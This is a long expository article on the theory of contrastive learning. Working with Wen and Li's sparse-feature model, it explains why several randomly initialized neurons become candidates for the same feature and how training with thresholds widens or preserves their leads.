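# Why several neurons compete for the same sparse feature in a contrastively trained network, and when a single neuron captures it

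## What is a sparse feature, and what does contrastive training ask of a neuron?

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on data without labels. It uses pairs of inputs that belong together, such as two crops of one photograph, along with unrelated inputs. Training adjusts the network until its outputs for the matching pair are alike and its outputs for the unrelated inputs are different. A neuron in such a network multiplies each coordinate of its input by a weight, adds up the products, and responds if the total is large enough. Much of the theory is about which patterns in the data those weights end up matching.

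Several neurons often end up matching the same pattern. In *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on artificial data built from nine patterns, or features. They measured how closely each of 24 neurons matched each feature by the squared cosine of the angle between the neuron's weights and the feature, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0.002 for random weights in their 500-dimensional input space. Neuron 4 matched Feature 2 strongly and no other feature. At least two other neurons partly matched Feature 2. Neuron 10 matched it at 0.18, Feature 7 at 0.15 and Feature 0 at 0.13, and Neuron 1 mixed Feature 2 with Feature 1. Feature 0 had two strong neurons, 6 and 17, in addition to the weaker match from Neuron 10.

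*Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wen and Li, 2021) worked out most of the mathematics behind pictures like this one, and Liao and colleagues extended it to features that differ in frequency. Both papers start from a loss, a model of the data, and a very simple network.

### Pairs and the loss

A positive pair is two inputs that should get similar outputs. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) make one by randomly cropping, recolouring and blurring the same image twice. The altered versions of all the other images in the batch serve as negatives, so a batch of 8,192 images gives 16,382 negatives for every positive pair.

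The usual loss (the number that training tries to make small) is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. It amounts to a multiple-choice test: given one input, pick its partner out of a line-up in which everything else is a negative. It remains in wide use. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which presents a family of models for searching visual documents, describes it as a popular choice for training retrieval models, and *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) takes it as the standard objective to be improved on. Wen and Li write it as

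$$\mathcal{L} = -\tau \log \frac{e^{\mathrm{Sim}(x,x')/\tau}}{\sum_{y \in \mathfrak{B}} e^{\mathrm{Sim}(x,y)/\tau}}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the positive pair, $\mathfrak{B}$ is the line-up ($x'$ and all the negatives), and $\tau$ is a positive number called the temperature. The similarity $\mathrm{Sim}(x,y)$ is the inner product of the network's two outputs. If the network has $m$ neurons and neuron $i$ outputs $h_i(x)$, then $\mathrm{Sim}(x,y) = \sum_i h_i(x)\,h_i(y)$. One technicality: when computing how to change the weights, Wen and Li treat the second output as a constant.

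Taking the logarithm of the fraction splits the loss in two:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathrm{Sim}(x,x') + \tau \log \sum_{y \in \mathfrak{B}} e^{\mathrm{Sim}(x,y)/\tau}$$

The term $-\mathrm{Sim}(x,x')$ falls as the positive pair becomes more similar, so minimizing it pulls positives together. The logarithm of the sum falls as $x$ becomes less similar to the members of the line-up, so minimizing it pushes negatives away. The positive is also in the line-up, which weakens the pull on it, as the next paragraph shows. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) makes this split precise for networks whose outputs all have length one. As the number of negatives goes to infinity, the pull term is smallest exactly when both members of every positive pair get the same output, and the push term is smallest when the outputs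 spread evenly over the sphere, provided the network can achieve that.

Each negative $y$ pushes with a weight equal to its share of the sum, $p_y = e^{\mathrm{Sim}(x,y)/\tau} / \sum_{y'} e^{\mathrm{Sim}(x,y')/\tau}$. The positive $x'$ pulls with weight $1 - p_{x'}$, which equals the total weight of the negatives. These weights depend on the temperature $\tau$. For example, suppose the positive has similarity 2 and two negatives have similarities 1 and 0. At $\tau = 1$, the positive has 67% of the sum, so it pulls with weight 0.33, and the closer negative does 73% of the pushing. At $\tau = 0.25$, the pull drops to 0.02 and the closer negative does 98% of the pushing. *Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) also reports that low temperatures concentrate the penalty on the few most similar negatives, while high temperatures spread it out.

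Most working systems rescale every output to length one before comparing outputs, but Wen and Li don't. Wang and Isola explain that without rescaling, a network can make the shares above arbitrarily lopsided just by making all its outputs longer. Wen and Li chose the version without rescaling because it is easier to analyse, and they point out that it still learns something useful on real images (more than 57% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark when a linear classifier reads the outputs). As a result, the length of a neuron's weights matters in their theory, as well as the direction.

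### A short signal in long noise

Wen and Li assume that every input is a list of $d_1$ numbers of the form

$$x = Mz + \xi$$

The features are the columns $M_1, \dots, M_d$ of the matrix $M$. They are orthogonal unit vectors in the input space, and none has an entry much larger than $1/\sqrt{d_1}$. The vector $z$ determines which features a sample contains. Its entry $z_j$ is 0 if feature $j$ is absent, and $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability if it is present. The entries are independent, and each is non-zero with probability of order $\log\log d / d$.

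That probability is what makes the features sparse. With $d$ of them available, a typical sample contains on the order of $\log\log d$, which for any realistic $d$ is a handful at most. (Why not simply $1/d$? Then a fixed fraction of samples would contain no feature at all. The extra factor makes that fraction shrink as $d$ grows.)

The remaining part, $\xi$, is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_\xi^2$ of order $\sqrt{\log d}/d$ in every coordinate. This noise is dense, meaning that every sample has it in every direction. Since $d_1$ can be far larger than $d$, the noise can have a much larger norm than the signal.

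It's easiest to see why this doesn't ruin everything with numbers. Take $d = 1{,}000$ features in an input space of $d_1 = 1{,}000{,}000$ coordinates, and set the unspecified constants to one. The calculation then gives about 1.9 features per sample, so $Mz$ has length about 1.4. The noise has length about 51. But to check for feature $j$ one takes the inner product of $x$ with $M_j$, which is

$$\langle x, M_j \rangle = z_j + \langle \xi, M_j \rangle$$

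because the other features are at right angles to $M_j$ and drop out. The noise got its length by adding up a million directions, and only one of them enters here. Its contribution has a standard deviation of 0.05. A feature that is present adds 1 or $-1$, about twenty standard deviations.

The network needs a threshold because feature $j$ is absent from 99.8% of samples, and in those samples the inner product is pure noise. Averaged over the whole data set, the noise accounts for more of the variance (0.0026) than the feature does (0.0019). Wen and Li note that for this reason a linear model fails a constant fraction of the time, even when given the correct features. Discarding every inner product between, say, $-0.5$ and $0.5$ removes almost all the noise and almost none of the signal.

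Features also differ from noise in that many samples contain the same feature $M_j$, whereas the noise vectors of two different samples are almost orthogonal. A representation built from noise could therefore tell individual samples apart but not group them.

Neuroscientists first proposed sparse coding as a model of vision, and it has long been used elsewhere too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting trained networks, apply the same template to a network's internal activations. It warns that such a tool does not recover a unique set of features. In Wen and Li's model, by contrast, the features are specified in advance, which is a large part of why one can prove anything about it. Wen and Li call the model provisional and think a hierarchical version would suit images better.

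### The network and the two views

The network has a single layer. Neuron $i$ has a weight vector $w_i$ and a threshold $b_i$, and outputs

$$h_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_i, x\rangle - b_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-\langle w_i, x\rangle - b_i)$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ is $s$ if $s$ is positive and 0 otherwise. So a neuron with threshold 0.3 outputs 0 when its inner product with the input is 0.2, outputs 0.7 when it is 1, and outputs $-0.7$ when it is $-1$. The two-sidedness is there because features come with both signs. The shape isn't arbitrary either: Bowren (2021), in *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications*, points out that when the features are at right angles, this kind of soft threshold gives the optimal sparse code.

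The weights start small and random. The threshold starts at zero, so $h_i(x)$ is $\langle w_i, x\rangle$ and the network is linear. Wen and Li later raise the threshold on a schedule rather than learning it in training.

The quantity to keep an eye on is the correlation of neuron $i$ with feature $j$, $\alpha_{ij} = \langle w_i, M_j\rangle$. (Divided by the length of $w_i$ it becomes the cosine, whose square Liao and colleagues plotted.) A neuron's input is then

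$$\langle w_i, x\rangle = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} z_j + \langle w_i, \xi \rangle$$

and a neuron that responds to feature $j$ is one for which $|\alpha_{ij}|$ is large enough to clear the threshold by itself.

Wen and Li still need positive pairs, and they use a stylised version of cropping that they call RandomMask. Toss a fair coin for each of the $d_1$ coordinates. One view of the sample keeps the coordinates that came up heads and has zeros elsewhere, and the other view keeps the tails. Doubling both views restores the scale:

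$$x^{+} = 2Dx, \qquad x^{++} = 2(I-D)x$$

with $D$ the diagonal matrix of coin tosses. The negatives are other samples, unmasked.

The two views share no coordinates, and the noise is independent across coordinates, so the noise in $x^+$ carries no information about the noise in $x^{++}$. A feature remains in both views because it is spread over all the coordinates, and half of them are enough to detect it. With the earlier numbers and a feature whose entries are perfectly even, the inner product of $M_j$ with its own masked and doubled copy is 1, give or take 0.001. The noise in the reading rises from 0.05 to 0.07, which is still small compared with a signal of size 1. Without the masks, the two views would have the same noise as well as the same features, and the network would learn the noise.

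Now the pieces fit together. Leaving aside weight decay (a slight, steady shrinking of all the weights), one step of training on one sample changes neuron $i$ in proportion to

$$\Big[(1-p_{x^{++}})\,h_i(x^{++}) \;-\; \sum_{s} p_s\, h_i(x_s)\Big]\, x^{+}$$

if the neuron responds to $x^+$, and not at all if it doesn't. Here $s$ runs over the negatives. (In Wen and Li's printed gradient the pull term has the wrong sign; Liao and colleagues have it right, and the growth that Wen and Li go on to derive needs the correct one.) If both views contain feature $j$ and the neuron already has some correlation with it, the pull adds a bit of $M_j$ to the weights with the sign that makes the correlation larger. The pull also adds some of the noise in $x^+$, but with a sign and size that depend on the other view, where that noise is missing, so over many samples it roughly averages out. A negative pushes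 back to the extent that it sets off the same neuron.

Training therefore favours a neuron that responds similarly to both halves of a sample and stays inactive for most other samples. A neuron that tracks a sparse feature does this. The loss doesn't specify which feature a neuron should track, and it doesn't prohibit two neurons from tracking the same one. The similarity is a sum over neurons, so the total is the same whichever neurons contribute to it.

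### Pure neurons and sole neurons

"A single neuron captures the feature" can therefore mean two things. It can mean that $M_j$ dominates the neuron's weights and every other feature is negligible there. We call such a neuron pure. It can also mean that no other neuron carries the feature to any substantial degree. We call such a neuron the feature's sole neuron. In the experiment of Liao and colleagues, Neurons 6 and 17 are both pure neurons for Feature 0, so neither is its sole neuron. A neuron that mixes two features, and so isn't pure, could still be the only one carrying either.

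People who measure the quality of representations have drawn this distinction for years under other names. *DCI-ES* (2022) uses disentanglement for how close each unit comes to capturing one factor, and completeness for how close each factor comes to needing one unit. Ridgeway and Mozer's *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) calls the corresponding properties modularity and compactness. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) still uses completeness. It takes the share that each of the $K$ units has in predicting a factor, divides the entropy of those shares by $\log K$, and subtracts the result from one. With 24 neurons, a feature captured by one neuron scores 1, a feature shared equally by two scores 0.78, and a feature shared equally by all 24 scores 0.

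A score of 1 may not be desirable. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) repeats the argument that forcing each factor into a single unit can backfire. For example, an angle represented by a single number jumps from $2\pi$ back to 0. That objection doesn't apply to features that are simply present (with a sign) or absent, so the only question here is what training produces.

Wen and Li prove that after enough training with the masks, every feature has at least a constant number of pure neurons, which are neurons that it alone dominates. Liao and colleagues prove a similar lower bound when some features are rarer than others. Wen and Li also prove an upper bound on how many neurons can have a given feature among their dominant ones, but with $m = d^{1.01}$ neurons that bound is $o(d^{0.01})$, which allows more than one.

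## Why do several neurons start out as candidates for the same feature?

Training starts from random weights, so by chance each neuron's weights correlate a little more strongly with some features than with others. Wen and Li begin their proof by sorting the neurons according to these correlations. A neuron is a candidate for a feature if its weights correlate unusually strongly with that feature. Each neuron's initial weights are drawn independently, so several neurons can be candidates for the same feature. If a network has enough neurons to give every feature a candidate, most features will have several, because chance produces many duplicates before it covers the last feature.

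### The two thresholds

At the start, neuron $i$'s correlation $\alpha_{ij}$ with each of the $d$ features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The draws are independent because the weights are Gaussian and the features are orthogonal. When $d$ is large, the largest of the $d$ draws has a size close to $\sigma_0\sqrt{2\log d}$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. A correlation above that level is therefore high even for the feature most correlated with the neuron.

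Wen and Li put neuron $i$ in the set $\mathcal{M}_j$, the candidates for feature $j$, if at the start

$$\alpha_{ij}^2 \;\ge\; c_2 \log d \cdot \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\alpha_{ik}^2$$

where $c_2$ is a constant slightly above 2. The sum divided by $d$ is the neuron's average squared correlation over all the features. So with 1,000 features, a candidate's squared correlation with feature $j$ has to be about 14 times its average. The comparison is with the neuron's own average, so the length of its weights makes no difference.

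Even a candidate neuron's weights barely align with its feature. With 1,000 features and a million input coordinates, the cosine between them is about 0.004 for a typical candidate.

A lucky neuron, one in the smaller set $\mathcal{M}^\star_j$, has a squared correlation with feature $j$ that passes a slightly higher threshold, with $c_1$ in place of $c_2$. Its squared correlation with every other feature stays at or below the lower threshold, whereas an ordinary candidate may pass that threshold for two or three features at once.

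The constants are $c_1 = 2 + 2(1-\gamma)c_0$ and $c_2 = c_1 - \gamma c_0$. There are $m = d^{1+c_0}$ neurons, so $c_0$ measures how far they outnumber the features. In Wen and Li's main theorem, $c_0$ is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is below 0.01. Both thresholds therefore use a constant of about 2.02, and the two constants differ by less than 0.0001. The favourite feature's guaranteed lead over the neuron's next best is thus less than 0.003%, but actual leads are usually much larger. A calculation from the normal distribution shows that, with 1,000 features, a neuron's strongest correlation exceeds its second strongest by about 8% on average.

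Both definitions compare the features within one neuron, not one neuron with another, so several neurons can be lucky for the same feature. Wen and Li also use the same thresholds for every feature, which makes sense as long as all features are equally common.

### Counting the candidates

Before the counting argument was used in contrastive learning, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) developed it in *Feature Purification* for a supervised problem, in which a network learns to give inputs one of two labels. Their inputs are also sparse combinations of features plus noise. They wanted to explain why small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can fool such a network, and why training on altered inputs helps. The counting argument applies to the ordinary training that comes before the training on altered inputs.

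It relies on how quickly the tails of a normal distribution thin out. The chance that a draw is more than $\sqrt{c\log d}$ standard deviations from zero, in either direction, is approximately

$$p \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi c \log d}}\; d^{-c/2}$$

With $m$ neurons, a feature has $mp$ candidates on average. A neuron is a candidate for $dp$ features on average.

These two averages explain why $c$ has to be close to 2. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $c = 1$, the average neuron would pass the threshold for 8.6 features, and no feature would stand out. With $c = 4$, a neuron would almost never pass the threshold for two features, but the network would need nearly seven million neurons to give each feature one candidate on average. With $c$ just above 2, a neuron passes the threshold for very few features, and in the limit of large $d$ the network needs only slightly more neurons than features.

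In the supervised problem, Allen-Zhu and Li require the sign of a lucky neuron's correlation with a feature to match the direction in which the feature pushes the label. Half of the otherwise lucky neurons fail this condition. Wen and Li drop it because contrastive training has no labels. A neuron that responds to a feature with the opposite sign does so for both members of a positive pair, so the product of its two outputs is the same.

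Wen and Li conclude from this count that, with high probability, every feature has at least on the order of $d^{\gamma c_0/4}$ lucky neurons and at most on the order of $d^{2\gamma c_0}$ candidates. They also show that each neuron is a candidate for a bounded number of features, and that any two features share at most on the order of $\log d$ candidates.

Since $d^{\gamma c_0/4}$ grows without limit, every feature eventually has many lucky neurons, but only when $d$ is extremely large. Suppose $d$ is one million, $m = d^{1.01}$ (about 1.15 million neurons), and $\gamma$ is as large as Wen and Li allow. The average number of neurons above the higher threshold is then $d^{0.0001}$, which the theorem depends on, times the square root in the formula for $p$. The first factor is about 1.001 and the second is about 0.15, so the average feature has about 0.15 such neurons, and most features have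 none. By the same formula, the average doesn't reach one until $d$ is around $10^{26{,}400}$.

The theorem is still correct, since it is a statement about the limit. Allen-Zhu and Li say that their proof extends to networks with many more neurons and that they kept the surplus small to simplify the notation. But the theorem doesn't imply that a network of realistic size, with barely more neurons than features, has many lucky neurons for each feature. To find out what happens at realistic sizes, one has to do the count with actual numbers.

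### A finite example

In a made-up network with 1,000 features, a neuron is a candidate for a feature if its correlation with that feature is more than $\sqrt{2\log 1000} \approx 3.72$ standard deviations from zero. Under a normal distribution, each neuron has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of this for any given feature. These numbers are not from either paper.

| Neurons | Average candidates per feature | Features with none | Features with exactly one | Features with several |
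|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 817 | 165 | 18 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 365 | 368 | 267 |
| 25,000 | 5.0 | 6 | 33 | 961 |
| 35,000 | 7.1 | 1 | 6 | 993 |

With 5,000 neurons, there is one candidate per feature on average, but about 36% of the features have none, about 37% have exactly one, and the rest have two or more. With 25,000 neurons, fewer than 1% of the features have none, but only about 3% have exactly one.

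No number of neurons gives both full coverage and one candidate per feature. If features have $\lambda$ candidates on average, the fraction with none is about $e^{-\lambda}$, and the fraction with exactly one is about $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$, which peaks at 37% when $\lambda = 1$. Reducing the expected number of features without a candidate to one requires $\lambda$ to be about $\log d$, or 6.9 here. Then only about seven features in a thousand have exactly one candidate. Even with 35,000 neurons, there is a better than even chance that at least one feature has no candidate.

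Wen and Li want a guarantee that covers every feature, which makes duplicate candidates unavoidable. For each feature, their bounds on the number of lucky neurons and candidates fail with a probability that shrinks faster than $1/d^4$. Under the simple formula above, a feature needs an average of $4\log d$ candidates for its chance of having none to fall to $1/d^4$, which is about 28 candidates when there are a thousand features.

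Several neurons start out as candidates for the same feature because their starting weights are random and independent. A neuron is no more likely to lean towards a feature with no candidates than towards one that already has ten. Someone who knew the features in advance could avoid this overlap by giving each neuron a different one.

In the same example, about 82% of neurons aren't candidates for any feature, 16% are candidates for one, and 2% are candidates for two or more. These percentages don't depend on the number of neurons. About 18% of the candidates for a given feature are also candidates for some other feature, and the definition of a lucky neuron excludes them. With 25,000 neurons, that leaves about four of the five candidates for a typical feature.

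In the 25,000-neuron network, the neuron most strongly correlated with a given feature leads the runner-up by only about 5% on average. The cutoff for being a candidate has no special significance, since neurons at 3.71 and 3.72 standard deviations start in practically the same position, yet only the second is a candidate. The threshold lets Wen and Li prove something about a whole group of neurons without following every small difference between them.

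### Does the start decide which neuron wins?

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, in their supervised setting, initialization determines which neurons can end up with a feature. They track the sets of candidate and lucky neurons through training, using thresholds that rise as the weights grow. A neuron that is lucky for a feature at initialization stays lucky for it. The candidate set can lose neurons but never gains any. Each neuron's final set of large features is, in their words, "solely determined by random initialization".

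If five neurons start as candidates for Feature 7, the theorem rules out the thousands of others but doesn't predict which of the five will capture it. Two lucky neurons can both become pure neurons for the same feature.

Allen-Zhu and Li call this process winning the lottery ticket, after the lottery ticket hypothesis of Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin. Frankle and Carbin proposed that a large network contains small subnetworks that can match the whole network's performance when trained alone from their original starting weights. Allen-Zhu and Li plot their version of the process in AlexNet, an image-recognition network, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set. Such a plot can show neurons growing towards features, but real photographs don't come with a list of true features to check the initial correlations against.

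They also report that in AlexNet and in ResNet-34, a deeper image network, most neurons' trained weights have little correlation with their initial weights, with cosines of about 0.2 or less. This is what one should expect even if the initial weights fully determine which feature each neuron learns. In the example with 1,000 features, a candidate at the threshold has a cosine of 0.12 with its feature, counting only the part of the weights that lies in the feature directions. If training turned that neuron into a perfect copy of the feature, its final weights would have a cosine of 0.12 with its initial ones.

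They also report that most pairs of trained neurons have low cosine similarity. This doesn't rule out duplicates, because if a thousand features had five neurons each, fewer than one pair in a thousand would share a feature.

### What the experiments add

If random starts work like lottery tickets, a network with more neurons has more tickets and should succeed more often. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* on a problem called sparse parity. It is like working out which $k$ of $n$ switches control a light, when flipping any one of those $k$ always changes it. The network sees random switch settings, each with the state of the light. The problem is hard because the light seems random unless one looks at all $k$ of those switches together.

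In part of their theory, each neuron starts with large weights on only $s$ randomly chosen switches, where $s$ is smaller than $k$. A neuron is good if all of its chosen switches are relevant. A good neuron has only $k - s$ switches left to find, and it needs far fewer examples to find them. The chance that a neuron starts out good is $\binom{k}{s}/\binom{n}{s}$. For 100 switches, four relevant ones and two large weights per neuron, this chance is 1 in 825. A network of 1,000 neurons would have 1.2 good neurons on average and about a 30% chance of having none. A network of 10,000 would have about 12 on average. As with sparse features, a network that is nearly certain to have one good neuron will usually have many.

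Edelman and colleagues then carried out about 200,000 training runs, with networks of 10 to 100,000 neurons and data sets of 100 to a million examples. They trained 50 networks at each combination of settings. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and took fewer steps. Starting each neuron with two non-zero weights helped further and worked best in the wide networks, though the researchers say they don't fully understand why two is the best number. Wider networks also did better with the standard random start, in which all the weights are non-zero.

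These results fit the idea that a wide network searches many random starts in parallel. They are weaker evidence about individual neurons, because width also changes other things about training, and a higher success rate doesn't show whether the neurons that started well are the ones that ended up learning the feature.

More recently, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, looked at individual neurons in small networks they trained to evaluate logical formulas. Each formula has several clauses and is true if any of them is true. A clause is true if four particular inputs are all true. Trained neurons handle the clauses with recognisable patterns of positive and negative weights. For example, a neuron that counts towards the answer "true" can detect a clause by having positive weights on all four of the clause's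 inputs. Bebchuk and Shavit could therefore identify which neuron carried which clause, after converting the weights back into the terms of the original inputs. A neuron often carries several clauses, and several neurons can carry the same clause.

They used a rewinding experiment to find out what a good start preserves. They trained a network with 32 neurons and 16 inputs, then used the trained network to choose which half of the first-layer weights to keep. They reset the kept weights to their initial values, fixed the other half at zero, and trained again. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen half.

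After retraining, about 53% of the patterns in the original trained network reappeared on the same neuron in the rewound network, compared with 20% with the random half. The rewound network was also nearly as accurate as the full one, at 76.7% against 77.1%, while the random version reached 73.6%. In a separate comparison across several settings, Bebchuk and Shavit also counted a pattern as recovered if it reappeared for the same clause on any neuron, and recovery was consistently higher by that measure. They conclude that a good start preserves a set of suitable positions for each pattern, and that the particular neuron is partly interchangeable.

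In the full network, with no weights removed, a good start also improved the chances that a position (one neuron paired with one clause) would end up with a complete pattern, but it wasn't required. Of the positions that ended up with a complete pattern, 59% had started with at most one of the four signs wrong, compared with 39% of all positions. The other 41% had started with two or more wrong.

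Promising positions failed more often on crowded neurons, meaning neurons that were also close to the patterns for many other clauses. In one rewound network, a neuron started with the pattern for a clause, but after training that pattern was on another neuron. If it had stayed, the original neuron would have carried four such patterns, but it ended with three. So several features can also compete for one neuron, and a neuron with a good start can lose a feature because it has too many others.

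The 53% may not apply to contrastive learning, for two reasons. First, this experiment and the parity experiments are supervised, so the labels determine which patterns are useful. Second, removing half of the weights changes the network's starting point as well as its size. Each remaining neuron has new correlations with every clause, which move some neurons closer to a pattern and others further away. In one run that kept a quarter of the weights, the masked network was already 85.6% accurate before any retraining. The 53% is therefore not the rate at which the same neurons would win if one trained an unchanged network twice from the same weights.

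Crowding should also matter less in Wen and Li's model. Bebchuk and Shavit's neurons have to share a small space, and each can carry several clauses. Wen and Li have more neurons than features, and each neuron is a candidate for only a few features. In the 1,000-feature example, about four in five of a feature's candidates have no second feature above the threshold, so there is little to displace the first one.

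## How does training turn a small lead into dominance?

A feature's strongest candidate usually starts only a few percent ahead of the runner-up. Wen and Li follow that lead through two stages of training. In stage I, all thresholds are zero and every correlation with a sparse feature grows by the same factor, so a 5% lead stays at 5%. Stage II begins when they raise the thresholds. Growth then depends on how far a neuron's correlation exceeds its threshold. A small difference in correlation can be a large difference in this excess, so the leads widen. This widening is limited, and several neurons can still end up dominated by the same feature.

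### Stage I: every neuron grows at the same rate

With a threshold of zero, the pull from a positive pair on neuron $i$'s weights is $\langle w_i, x^{++}\rangle\,x^{+}$. The effect on the correlation with feature $j$ is the part of this pull that lies along $M_j$. Averaged over the data, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle w_i, x^{++}\rangle\,\langle x^{+}, M_j\rangle\big] \;\approx\; \alpha_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[z_j^2] \;=\; \alpha_{ij}\,p, \qquad p = \frac{C\log\log d}{d}$$

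where $p$ is the probability that a sample contains the feature and $C$ is a constant. Everything else in the product averages out, except for a small error from the masks, of order $\|w_i\|/d_1$ up to logarithmic factors.

The negatives have almost no effect yet. The weights are so small that all similarities are close to zero, and every member of the line-up has nearly the same share of the sum. The negatives are also unrelated to $x^+$ and as likely to produce a positive output as a negative one, so their pushes cancel on average. One training step therefore gives

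$$\alpha_{ij}^{(t+1)} \;\approx\; \Big(1 - \eta\lambda + \frac{\eta\, C\log\log d}{d}\Big)\,\alpha_{ij}^{(t)}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of each step) and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay.

The factor in brackets is the same for every neuron. If two neurons have correlations of 1.20 and 1.02 in arbitrary units, thousandfold growth raises them to 1,200 and 1,020. The gap is a thousand times larger, but the first neuron is still 18% ahead. In Liao and colleagues' version, the growth term also contains the feature's relative frequency, which makes common features grow faster than rare ones but doesn't favour one neuron over another for the same feature.

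Apart from weight decay, training leaves the weights almost unchanged along noise directions, which are at right angles to all the features. Only the noise has a component in these directions, and it is independent between the two views, so the average pull is close to zero. Without the masks, the weights would grow in these directions too. With 1,000 features and all constants set to one, the growth per step would be about $0.0046\eta$ along a feature and $0.0026\eta$ along each noise direction, compared with $0.0019\eta$ and zero with the masks. Preventing this noise growth matters because an input space of a million coordinates has 999 noise directions for every feature.

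Stage I increases the share of each neuron's weights that lies in feature directions, but doesn't change which feature the neuron favours. In the example with a million coordinates, only a thousandth of a neuron's squared length lies in feature directions at the start. By the time the feature part has outgrown the noise part, a typical candidate's cosine with its feature has risen from about 0.004 to about 0.12.

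Wen and Li give two very different definitions of when stage I ends. In the main text, it ends when every weight vector is at least $1{,}000/c_0$ times its initial length, which is 100,000 times for $c_0 = 0.01$. In the example, that would take about 775,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, ignoring weight decay. In the appendix, it ends when the squared length has roughly doubled, after about 179,000 steps. At that point, noise still makes up half of the squared length, and a neuron that barely qualifies as lucky would be about 29% below the next threshold. The argument therefore works only with the later time.

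### Stage II: growth depends on the excess over the threshold

At the end of stage I, Wen and Li set each neuron's threshold to

$$b_i = \sqrt{\frac{2\log d}{d}}\;\|w_i\|$$

With 1,000 features, a neuron's threshold is 0.12 times the length of its weights, very slightly below the cutoff for being a candidate. A feature's candidates therefore start stage II just above their thresholds, and nearly all other neurons start below theirs.

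Lemma D.3 in their appendix gives the new pull along a feature. For a neuron with $\alpha_{ij} > b_i$, it is approximately

$$(\alpha_{ij} - b_i)\;\mathbb{E}\big[z_j^2\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{both}}\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{\text{both}}$ is 1 if both views take the neuron past its threshold in the same direction, and 0 otherwise. The threshold appears in the formula because the pull is proportional to the neuron's output. When a view contains the feature, the output is about $\alpha_{ij} - b_i$, where in stage I it was $\alpha_{ij}$. If $d$ is large, both views nearly always pass the threshold when the feature is present, so the expectation is close to $p$.

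A neuron below its threshold gets no output from the feature alone. It grows only in samples where noise or another feature happens to lift its input past the threshold. Wen and Li show that such samples are rare enough, for large $d$, to make its growth rate smaller than $p$ by a power of $\log d$. Leaving out the small error terms, the update is

$$\alpha_{ij}^{(t+1)} \approx \begin{cases} (1-\eta\lambda)\,\alpha_{ij}^{(t)} + \eta p\,\big(\alpha_{ij}^{(t)} - b_i^{(t)}\big) & \text{above the threshold} \\[2pt] (1-\eta\lambda)\,\alpha_{ij}^{(t)} & \text{below it} \end{cases}$$

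The recursion printed in their proof instead multiplies $(\alpha_{ij} - b_i)$ by roughly $1 + \eta p$ and takes the result as the new correlation, so it subtracts the threshold from the whole correlation at every step. A neuron with a correlation of 1.20 and a threshold of 1 would fall to about 0.20 in a single step. Lemma D.3 implies that the threshold should be subtracted only in the increment, as above.

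### Two neurons and one threshold

An invented example with two neurons, A and B, shows how a lead widens. Both have a threshold fixed at 1. There is no weight decay, there are no negatives, and both neurons respond whenever the feature is present. If $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate, then $d\alpha/dt = p(\alpha - 1)$, and so

$$\alpha(t) = 1 + (\alpha_0 - 1)\,e^{pt}$$

Neuron A starts at 1.20 and Neuron B at 1.02.

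| $pt$ | Neuron A | Neuron B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.02 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.05 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 2.48 | 1.15 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 5.02 | 1.40 | 3.58 |
| 5 | 30.7 | 3.97 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 597 | 60.6 | 9.9 |

The two correlations start at 1.20 and 1.02, a ratio of 1.18. Their excesses over the threshold of 1 start at 0.20 and 0.02, and the ratio of the excesses stays at 10 throughout training. Once both correlations are far above 1, subtracting 1 makes little difference, so the ratio of the correlations approaches 10 too.

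Neuron B follows the same growth curve as Neuron A with a delay, because it first has to grow from 1.02 to 1.20, and growth is very slow that close to the threshold. Neuron A does not slow Neuron B's growth. A neuron starting at 0.98 would not grow at all.

The outcome depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the ratio between the same two neurons would approach 2.5. At 1.01, it would approach 19, and at 1.03, Neuron B would never grow.

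In Wen and Li's procedure, the threshold rises in proportion to the length of the neuron's weights. At first this has little effect, because the feature makes up only a small part of the weights and the correlation can grow severalfold before the length changes much. Later, when the feature makes up most of the weights, the length and the correlation grow together, so the threshold is a constant fraction of the correlation. Both neurons then grow at the same percentage rate again, and the ratio between them stops changing. With 1,000 features and thresholds that stay at 0.12 times the length, the ratio between Neurons A and B ends up at about 7.9.

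Wen and Li's schedule has another rule that causes trouble at realistic sizes. Even if the weights don't get any longer, the threshold rises by a factor of $1 + \eta/d$ at every step. A neuron keeps ahead of this only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{b} \;>\; \frac{1}{1 - \frac{1}{C\log\log d}}$$

With 1,000 features and $C = 1$, the right-hand side is about 2.07, so Neurons A and B would both fall behind their thresholds and stop growing. With $C = 10$, or about 19 features per sample, the requirement falls to 1.05, and only Neuron A would meet it. The right-hand side approaches 1 as $d$ goes to infinity, so the argument works in the limit. But $\log\log d$ grows very slowly. With $C = 1$, a neuron that starts 1% above its threshold meets the requirement only when $\log\log d$ reaches about 100.

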